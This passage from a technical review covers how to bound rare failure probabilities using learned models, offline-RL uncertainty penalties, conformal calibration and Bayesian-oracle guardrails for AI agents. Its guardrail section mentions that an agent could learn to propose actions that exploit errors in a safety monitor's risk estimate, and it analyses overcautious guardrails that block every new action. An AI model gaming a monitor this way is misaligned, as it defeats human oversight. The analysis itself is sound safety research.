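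Both methods did well by the standards of 2020. On D4RL, a benchmark of recorded runs from simulated robots, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. MOPO averaged 37 over 12 data sets, compared with 24 for a similar method without the penalty, and MOReL averaged 64. The penalty still let policies go beyond the data. In one test, a two-legged robot had to jump while running, but the data showed it only running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 on this task, the policy trained without the penalty scored 2,971, and MOPO's policy scored 4,017.

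### A novelty detector for a visual world model

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, built a soft support constraint for a world model. The model compresses each camera image into a representation and predicts how each robot action will change it. They also trained a variational autoencoder, using the same images, to compress and reconstruct these representations. The autoencoder should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error serves as a measure of novelty.

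The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find a sequence of actions with a low total cost,

L = L_goal + w(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T),

where L_goal is the difference between the final predicted state and the goal, L₁ to L_T are the reconstruction errors of the predicted states, and w is a weight that the user chooses. Jing and Boularias tested the planner on a simulated robot arm that moved small particles, a rope and a cloth. The table shows how much each weight changed the average distance from the goal over five scenes, compared with a weight of zero. A negative number means that the arm ended closer to the goal.

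| Weight w | Particles | Rope | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | +8% | −27% | −20% |
| 0.25 | −7% | −18% | −42% |
| 0.375 | −6% | −16% | −11% |
| 0.5 | −1% | −7% | −34% |

A weight of 0.25 improved results on all three tasks, but each task had only five scenes, so chance could have affected the results a lot. Jing and Boularias acknowledge that the method is biased against unseen states.

The detector checks whether a predicted state looks familiar, not whether the prediction is right. If a robot drops an object but the model predicts a successful lift, the predicted state looks familiar and adds little to the cost. The detector can therefore flag false failures that look strange, but not real failures that the model predicts as ordinary successes.

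### Complaints about excessive pessimism

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty penalties keep a policy close to the data even where the model would generalize correctly. Its method, PSPO, omits the penalty and generates simulated steps by drawing from ten learned models, giving more weight to those consistent with its current estimates of future return. PSPO averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL data sets, compared with 88.2 for the next best method and 65.1 for MOReL.

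PSPO still limits how far the policy can move from the one that collected the data, and removing this limit lowered the scores by 5% to 79%. Its models also consistently predicted higher returns than the real ones. The policy improved despite this bias, but a similar bias in a failure probability would make the estimate itself wrong. The weights PSPO gives its models are also unsuitable for averaging failure probabilities, because they measure agreement with the agent's return estimates instead of with recorded transitions.

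In *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found excessive pessimism in RAMBO, which does not use uncertainty estimates. RAMBO trains the model to fit the data while also predicting outcomes that are bad for the policy. In their example, this second aim had no clear effect at its original weight of 0.0003, but at 0.05 the estimated returns fell to extremely negative values. Their alternative, ROMI, trains the model toward the worst next state within a distance ξ of the recorded one. ROMI's scores across 12 data sets totaled 954, compared with 804 for RAMBO and 770 for MOPO.

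ROMI is still pessimistic, but the user can control how pessimistic it is through ξ. A rare-event sampler in such a model would give a failure probability that depends on ξ, because the model is no longer trained to reproduce the frequencies in the data. The benchmark scores are average returns, so they provide little information about rare failures.

### A penalty in the proposal

A penalty can change either which states a rare-event sampler draws or which states count as failures. In the table's small example, the model has the right frequency for each kind of run but mispredicts whether one kind fails.

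| Kind of run | Frequency per million | Fails in the model | Fails in the system | Model's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failure | 2 | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Unfamiliar real failure | 3 | Yes | Yes | High |
| Unfamiliar false failure | 1 | Yes | No | High |
| Everything else | 999,994 | No | No | Low |

The model's failure probability m is 6 per million, and the system's failure probability p is 5 per million.

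Suppose the penalty affects only the proposal. As before, f(x) is the model's density and I(x) is 1 if the run fails in the model. A penalized version of the ideal proposal is

q(x) = I(x) f(x) e^(−λu(x))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight f(x)/q(x) is Z e^(λu(x)), which is larger for the states that the penalty made less common. As with any other proposal, the weights cancel q, so the expected value of the estimate is still m.

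If the penalty makes unfamiliar failures ten times less common relative to familiar ones, Z is 2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.4 per million. About 83% of the draws are familiar failures with a weight of 2.4 per million, and 17% are unfamiliar ones with a weight of 24 per million. The average weight is 6 per million, the same as without the penalty, and it still includes the false failure. The penalty changes only the sampling error. Reducing that error to 10% now takes 180 draws, whereas the unpenalized ideal proposal would need one.

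A severe penalty can still cause the estimate to miss part of the failure probability, as can a surrogate that assigns almost no probability to a real failure. If the penalty makes unfamiliar failures a thousand times less common, there is an 82% chance that 100 draws include none, and the estimate is then about 2 per million. If the proposal excludes unfamiliar states completely, the estimate is 2 per million no matter how many draws are taken.

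In splitting, adding an uncertainty penalty to the score used to choose which runs to copy also leaves the expected estimate unchanged, under the same condition as for any other score function.

### A penalty in the definition of failure

The answer does change if the penalty or constraint affects which runs count as failures. Let K(x) be 1 if a run stays inside the support and 0 otherwise. If runs that leave the support do not count as failures, the sampler estimates

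m_K = ∫ I(x) K(x) f(x) dx.

m_K is the probability that a run fails in the model without leaving the support. It cannot exceed m, because K(x) is at most 1. In the example, m_K is 2 per million. The constraint removes one false failure and three real ones per million runs, so the estimate goes from 20% too high to 60% too low.

The result would be better if more of the unfamiliar failures were false. If three of the four were false, p would be 3 per million, and the constraint would change an estimate of twice the true value into one 33% too low. In both cases, the sampler would report 6 per million without the constraint and 2 with it, so its output cannot show which case applies. A constraint also cannot restore missed failures, because the model never counted them.

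Some users might discard the runs that leave the support and compute the failure rate among the rest. This gives m_K/P(K), where P(K) is the probability that a run stays inside the support. The result is close to m_K if few runs leave, but it can exceed m if the runs that leave fail less often than those that stay.

In splitting, the effect of a halting rule like MOReL's compounds across levels. If the rule ends 20% of the promising runs at each of the last three levels and counts them as safe, the estimate falls to about half of what it would otherwise be. The fraction of runs halted could be much higher near a rare failure, because the training data contain few states there.

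A soft penalty can have an even larger effect. In the running example, where failure means X above 5, suppose the uncertainty u is zero up to X = 4 and X − 4 above it, and the user counts a failure only when the penalized value X − λu exceeds 5. With λ = 0.2, X must exceed 5.25, which makes the estimate about a quarter of the true probability. With λ = 0.5, X must exceed 6, and the estimate is about 290 times too low. With λ = 1, the penalized value never exceeds 4, so the estimate is zero.

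Even the probability of leaving the support can be wrong in the model. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined policies trained with MOPO and a later penalty method on a simulated one-legged robot. Runs in the learned model closely matched the recorded data, but in the original environment the same policies reached states outside it.

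### Why caution reverses

An uncertainty penalty makes a planner more cautious by lowering the predicted return of routes through states where the model's predictions are uncertain. The planner may lose some reward by choosing another route, but it is less likely to rely on a false prediction of success.

Penalizing or excluding uncertain states lowers the estimated risk of harm. By MOPO's theorem, the penalized return is a lower bound on the true return. If the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the true return is the probability of failure, apart from discounting, so the penalized return is a lower bound on that probability. A safety decision needs an upper bound, so a cautious estimate would have to add the uncertainty or count unknown states as failures.

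Suppose a guardrail is meant to block any action with a harm probability above 4 per million. In the example, it would correctly block the action if it used the full model's estimate of 6, since the true value is 5, but it would allow the action if it used the constrained estimate of 2. An action so unusual that all its consequences lay outside the support would have an estimated harm probability of zero.

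A support constraint is more useful when the aim is to find failures that engineers can fix. In adaptive stress testing, for example, a penalty on unfamiliar states could reduce the number of false failures engineers have to check. But if the search finds nothing, that is evidence only about familiar states.

### Rare-event methods that stay near the data

Protein designers have combined rare-event sampling with a preference for familiar states. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, wanted to find proteins that glow more brightly than any in their data. A learned model, which they call an oracle, predicts a protein's brightness from its sequence. A direct search for the highest prediction can end in sequences where the oracle is wrong, so they also fitted a distribution p(x) to the oracle's training sequences. Their target is

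p(x | S) = P(S | x) p(x)/P(S),

where S is the event that the protein is bright enough and P(S | x) is the oracle's probability of that event for sequence x.

The denominator P(S) is a rare-event probability in the learned model, where P(S | x) replaces I(x) and p(x) replaces f(x). The target is therefore the ideal proposal for estimating P(S). Brookes and colleagues approximate it with a version of the cross-entropy method that gradually raises the required brightness. They weight each draw by P(S | x) and by the ratio of p(x) to the current proposal, so sequences that are very improbable under p(x) have little influence. They do not estimate P(S) itself because they can run the search without it.

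The distribution p(x) thus gives strange sequences low weight without a separate penalty, much as the model's density does in a rare-event sampler. This weighting does little to prevent errors when the false region is more probable than the real one, as in the earlier pocket model.

Brookes and colleagues compared their method with seven others in a simulation, where a statistical model fitted to real fluorescence data defined the true brightness. They trained the oracles on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth, so a search for bright proteins had to go beyond the training data. Three of the methods used neither p(x) nor any other information about which sequences were familiar. These found sequences with high predicted but low true brightness, whether the oracle was a single neural network or an ensemble of 5 or 20. The method that used p(x) reached the highest true brightness.

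This is evidence that an ensemble alone does not prevent a search from exploiting model errors, but it does not prove that the networks agreed on the wrong answer. If the mean prediction is below the required brightness, greater uncertainty raises the probability of exceeding it, so the search can favor uncertain predictions.

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the oracle as the search distribution changes. They define the oracle gap as the average absolute difference between the true and predicted values of P(S | x) under the current search distribution. If the gap is ε, the search's predicted success rate is within ε of the true one. They reduce the gap indirectly by retraining on the original data, with each training point weighted by its density under the search distribution divided by its density under the training distribution.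 This improved the designs in their experiments, but they say it is not clear how to estimate the gap.

Reweighting works only while the search distribution overlaps the data. Fannjiang and Listgarten monitor the overlap with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each training point. Suppose 100,000 training points come from a standard normal distribution and the search distribution is the same distribution shifted to a higher mean. The effective sample size is about 37,000 for a mean of 1, 1,800 for 2 and 12 for 3. For a mean of 5, a few extreme points have almost all the weight, and there is a 97% chance that no training point is above 5.

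### How reliable the uncertainty estimates are

A penalty or threshold based on an ensemble works only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. For any one prediction, the networks' average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (error of the mean prediction)² + variance between networks.

Disagreement measures only the second part. Suppose five networks predict safety margins of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 for a state whose true margin is −1. Their predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.06, but their mean is wrong by 3, and all five classify a failure as safe. Networks with the same design and training data can easily share such an error because they tend to extrapolate in similar ways.

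In the cart experiment, an ensemble of the programs written from runs without wall contact would all predict that the cart can pass through the wall, so a penalty on their disagreement would be zero there. A detector based on distance from the data could flag the states beyond the wall, but it would also flag unfamiliar states that the programs predict correctly.

Chemists have measured the problem in learned interatomic potentials, including the liquid-water models that disagreed with each other by considerably less than their errors. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, attribute part of the general problem to uncertainty estimates that do not model prediction errors directly. They used known errors to train a small network that rescales the uncertainty for each atom's surroundings, and report that this improved the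 correlation between uncertainty and error by an order of magnitude.

Ho and colleagues build on conformal prediction, which divides each known error in a calibration set by the model's uncertainty estimate, finds a high quantile of these ratios, and multiplies future uncertainty estimates by it. With the 99% quantile, the true error should stay within the rescaled uncertainty at least 99% of the time. Their method gives up this exact guarantee to make the uncertainty follow the actual errors more closely.

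A 99% guarantee is too weak for rare failures, because if failures make up one state in a million, the uncertainty could be too small at every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. Reducing the exceptions to one in a million would take about a million calibration points. The guarantee also assumes that new states come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Ho and colleagues warn that standard conformal prediction is highly sensitive to changes in that distribution, and a rare-event sampler changes it by drawing mostly from the tail.

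## Can model error be turned into a bound on the probability?

An engineer can bound the failure probability by calculating it twice, counting the unknown states first as safe and then as failing. If the engineer has classified all the other states correctly, the true probability lies between the two results, and the second is the upper bound that a safety decision needs.

If confirmed failures have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and unknown states have a probability of 10⁻⁴, the failure probability is between 10⁻⁶ and 1.01 × 10⁻⁴. Unknown states account for 99% of the upper bound. More runs of the learned model would give a more precise estimate of their probability but would not reduce it, because the model's predictions in those states are unreliable.

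Runs of a trusted simulator can lower the upper bound on the failure probability. If 3,000 runs drawn from the unknown states contain no failures, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 of those states fails. The upper bound then drops to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation would need about 2.7 million runs without a failure to support the same bound.

A proof can also shrink the set of inputs on which failure is possible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes using symbolic reasoning to prove that a program works on every input outside some leftover region. The failure probability cannot exceed the probability of that region. Certifying a bound of 10⁻⁹ by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure, but it takes no runs if the leftover region has a probability below 10⁻⁹.

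Both calculations use the true probability of each kind of state. If a learned model makes the unknown states three times too rare, the upper end should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and the interval from the model is wrong. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification under General Moment Constraints on Input Subdomains* (2025) computes the lowest and highest failure probabilities over all input distributions with certain known averages, which avoids choosing a single distribution. For a true probability of 0.0999, the limits were 0.0916 and 0.1181. For a true probability of 0.00988, they were 0.00087 and 0.0267, a much wider range in relative terms.

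### What a certifier needs

Many surrogate methods converge as the training data grows without limit, but a certifier has to judge an estimate made from one training set. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 even if the method would converge with more data.

Bousquet asks for guarantees that hold at a practical sample size, such as a limit on the chance that the error exceeds a stated amount. He would also like an upper bound of the same order of magnitude as the true probability, since an upper bound of 1 is always correct but useless.

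The simplest way to bound the probability is to use a known maximum error. In the running example, if the surrogate places the boundary at 5 and its margin is never wrong by more than 0.1, p is between 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. *Fast Risk Certification of Candidate Trajectories under Uncertain Time-Varying Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea to approve planned paths. A path passes only if the surrogate's risk measure satisfies the limit with a margin of at least the maximum error. The proof holds for any surrogate, as long as the maximum error is correct.

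### Bounds from known geometry

Sometimes an engineer knows enough about the system to apply the result of one run to many other states. Suppose the safety margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between states. If a trusted run gives a margin of 1, every state within a distance of 0.5 is safe.

*Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for bounding a failure probability. The algorithm runs the simulator at the centre of a cube of inputs and labels the cube as failing, safe or uncertain. It then splits each uncertain cube into smaller ones and repeats the process. The total probability of the failing cubes is the lower bound, and adding the probability of the uncertain cubes gives the upper bound.

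With d inputs, where d is at least 2, the gap between the bounds shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

n^(−1/(d−1)),

where n is the number of simulator runs. Making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs with two inputs, but 100,000 times as many with six. Bernard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate under their assumptions. If the probabilities of the cubes have to be estimated by sampling, this adds a second error that needs no further simulator runs to reduce. The gap itself shrinks only with runs of the simulator.

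The method needs an upper limit on how fast the margin can change. Bousquet notes that researchers can now calculate such limits for neural networks, but a limit for the surrogate does not apply to the system it imitates. For an abrupt rule, like the wall that stopped the cart, there may be no finite limit.

Monotonicity is another useful property. Suppose a beam's load and weakness are independent and each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that raising either can never turn a failure into a success. The beam fails when their sum exceeds 1.98, but the engineer does not know this threshold. The true failure probability is 0.02²/2, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, and four runs are enough to bound it.

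1. A beam with load 0.98 and weakness 1 survives, so every beam with a load of 0.98 or less survives.
2. A beam with load 1 and weakness 0.98 survives, so only beams with both values above 0.98 can fail. Their probability is 0.02², or 4 × 10⁻⁴.
3. A beam with load 0.99 and weakness 0.992 fails, so every beam that is at least as heavily loaded and at least as weak also fails. This gives a lower bound of 0.01 × 0.008, or 8 × 10⁻⁵.
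4. A beam with both values at 0.99 survives, which removes another 0.01² from the upper bound and leaves 3 × 10⁻⁴.

A real search would need more runs because we would not know in advance which cases to run. The bounds also depend entirely on monotonicity. If the beam resonated and broke under a moderate load, we would wrongly classify that failure as safe based on the first run.

Bousquet collected typical results for both properties.

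| Known property | Inputs | Simulator runs | True probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on rate of change | 1 | 32 | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Monotonicity | 3 | 200 | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monotonicity | 4 | 200 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monotonicity | 5 | 250 | 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Monotonicity | 6 | 300 | 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² |

With three inputs the bound is twice the true value, and with six it is twelve times as large as the true value. A simulated flight with a random gust at each of 100 steps has at least 100 inputs.

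In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) study systems that evolve in steps. They bound the difference between a simple model's next state and the average next state in a more realistic simulator. To do this, they run the simulator from a grid of states and use a limit on the rate of change to cover the states in between. The bound can help in designing a controller, but it covers only the average next state, so it doesn't limit how often a rare disturbance pushes the system much further.

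### Conservative sets from Gaussian processes

When no such property is known, a Gaussian process can provide a probabilistic bound instead. In *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016) look for the largest set of inputs that, under the Gaussian process, has at least a 95% chance of containing only safe inputs. Counting everything outside this set as failing gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence.

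The 95% applies to the whole set, which is stricter than requiring each input to be safe with 95% probability. In one of their examples, a set chosen input by input had only an 87% chance of being entirely correct. Reaching 95% for the whole set required keeping only inputs that were each at least 98.7% likely to belong.

Azzimonti and colleagues tested the method on a nuclear storage facility, looking for combinations of plutonium oxide density and surrounding water thickness that stay safely below the threshold for a chain reaction. Bousquet reports that this took about 200 simulator runs, while Azzimonti and colleagues describe 75, of which the method chose 60 adaptively. In artificial tests with five inputs, the conservative set covered only about a thousandth of the region it was meant to recover, even after 120 extra runs. If that region were the safe one, the method would count nearly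 all of it as failing.

Azzimonti and colleagues warn that the set may not be conservative if the Gaussian process is unreliable. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) reduces this dependence by using conformal prediction to set an interval around each predicted margin. Counting only the inputs whose whole interval lies in the failure range gives a lower bound on p, and adding those whose interval partly overlaps that range gives an upper bound.

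On a function with many separate failure regions, a standard Gaussian-process method missed some of them and gave an estimate 26% too low, while the conformal versions came within 1%. But the intervals had a target coverage of only 90%, and failures made up 0.2% to 7% of the inputs. The 10% of inputs where the true value may fall outside the interval could therefore include every failure, even though Jaber and colleagues call the bounds certified.

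### Deliberately biased surrogates

Another approach is to make the surrogate pessimistic on purpose. The engineer compares its predicted margins with the simulator's on fresh test inputs, finds the largest overestimate and subtracts it from every prediction. Bousquet describes a theorem that limits how often the shifted surrogate still overestimates the margin. With probability at least 1 − α, the share of such inputs is at most

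C ln(n/α)/n,

where n is the number of test inputs and C is a constant below 6. The result holds for any number of inputs to the simulator.

The remaining exceptions could all be real failures, so their share must be well below p for the bound to be useful. Bousquet calculates that even bringing the share down to p, with a chance p that the guarantee fails, takes about 512 test runs for p = 0.1 and 8,280 for p = 0.01. The same formula gives about 200 million for p = 10⁻⁶, twice as many as plain simulation needs to estimate p to within 10%.

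With fewer runs, the shifted surrogate often failed to give an upper bound. Bousquet tested small neural networks trained on 50 points per input.

| True probability | Inputs | Average "upper bound" | Share of bounds below the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.112 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.131 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.0028 | 18% |
| 0.001 | 4 | 0.0062 | 34% |

In the last row, the average bound was six times too high, yet a third were too low. A related method trains the surrogate and the shift together, and requires the surrogate to predict outcomes worse than any given threshold at least as often as they occur in the data. Its bounds held in the published tests that Bousquet lists, where the failure probabilities were 5% and 10%. If the training set contains no failures, this requirement does little to constrain the surrogate's failure probability.

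### Averaging over models or taking the worst

The methods so far bound the error of one model. Another approach is to look at the predictions of many models. Suppose the data rule out all but three theories of how a proposed action would turn out.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10⁻⁷ |
| B | 0.09 | 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 0.01 | 10⁻² |

The average, weighted by posterior probability, is 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and 99% of it comes from C. Dubourg's augmented failure probability is an average of this kind. If the posterior probabilities are well calibrated, the average matches the frequency of harm over many similar decisions. But for this one action, it is too high by a factor of about 1,000 if A is true and too low by a factor of about 99 if C is true.

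The worst case, 10⁻², is an upper bound whichever of the three theories is true. This bound does not account for how implausible C is, so we need a rule for which theories are plausible enough to include.

### The Bayesian oracle bound

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes two such rules for a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. The first applies when the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. It picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and harm probability, which is C in the table. Once there is enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

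The second rule allows the observations to depend on each other and the distribution to change over time. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and the posteriors of all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A and B but drops C, so the bound is 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the average. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 10⁻². A worst-case bound therefore exceeds the average only if α is small enough.

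The theorem shows how small α has to be. If the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability does not rise on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior. In that case, if its prior was 0.02, any α below 0.001 keeps it in the set at all times, and the bound holds for every action.

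The theorem assumes that the true theory is in the collection and has a prior probability above zero, that the collection is countable (its members can be put in a numbered list), and that the posterior is exact. A practical system would have to approximate the posterior and, each time it judged an action, search for the plausible theory that assigns that action the highest risk. If the search missed that theory, the bound would be too low. Bengio and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn to propose actions that exploit errors in the risk estimate.

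The rules were tested in a small game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the average reward of each action depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. Any reward above a set threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The collection held one theory for each of the 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start, so it always included the true theory.

Over 10,000 games, the second rule rejected almost every action when α was near zero, which led to few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like averaging over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The experiment shows a trade-off between caution and reward, but no clear advantage for using the worst case over the average. For 95% confidence, the theorem would require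 α to be below 0.00005.

The bound was also less reliable for dangerous actions, where it mattered most. With a large α, it was above the true harm probability for many actions, but it was usually below 50% for actions whose true harm probability was 50%.

### When every model has the same blind spot

If all the candidate models come from the same data, even the worst case among them can underestimate the probability of harm. In the cart experiment, if harm means hitting the wall, every program written from runs without wall contact gives it a probability of zero, so the worst-case estimate is also zero. Adding more programs written from the same runs would not help.

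The theorem does not cover this case, because the true theory is missing from the collection. Bengio and colleagues give a simple example in which the true probability of harm is 0.5, but the only two theories put it at 0.4 and 0.6. As data accumulate, the posterior swings indefinitely between placing almost all its weight on one theory and almost all on the other. Whenever the 0.4 theory has almost all the weight, the second rule drops the other theory and gives a bound below the true probability.

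When the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior can still concentrate on the candidates closest to the true theory in relative entropy. As shown earlier, however, a theory can be close in relative entropy and still have a huge error in a tail probability.

The result is different if the prior includes the possibility of a wall. Suppose a theory with a wall at position 10 has a prior of 1%, and a theory without one has the other 99%. Runs that never reach position 10 are equally likely under both theories, so the wall theory's posterior stays at 1% however many such runs there are. Any α of 0.01 or less keeps it in the set, and the bound then accounts for the wall, but only because the prior included it.

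*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that the guarantee is circular, because knowing that the set contains the true theory requires already knowing that the world model is adequate, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. This is a serious problem for a guardrail that has to judge every kind of action. But the critique goes too far in treating the bound as worthless without the true theory. For a given action, the bound is correct if at least one theory in the set gives harm at least its true probability, even if that theory is wrong about everything else. Without the true theory, though, there is no assurance that the set contains such a theory for every action.

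### Would a cautious bound forbid everything?

Broadening the collection to avoid blind spots creates the opposite problem, excessive caution. One possible theory is that the world works as observed so far, but any untried action leads to disaster. No record of past actions can count against this theory. If its prior is high enough to keep it in the set, the guardrail will block every new action.

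Bengio and colleagues accept that some simple theories could make harmless actions look dangerous no matter how much data there are, and they leave open how to limit this. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, since one safe demonstration rules out a theory that predicted the action would certainly cause disaster.

Discrediting a theory takes many more safe demonstrations when the theory predicts a small probability of harm. If it gives an action a harm probability of one in 1,000, each safe demonstration lowers its plausibility by only 0.1% relative to a theory that predicts no harm. Reducing its relative plausibility twentyfold takes about 3,000 demonstrations, or about three million if the harm probability is one in a million. The mentor also has to know that an action is safe before demonstrating it, which is hardest for the unfamiliar actions that the guardrail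 blocks.
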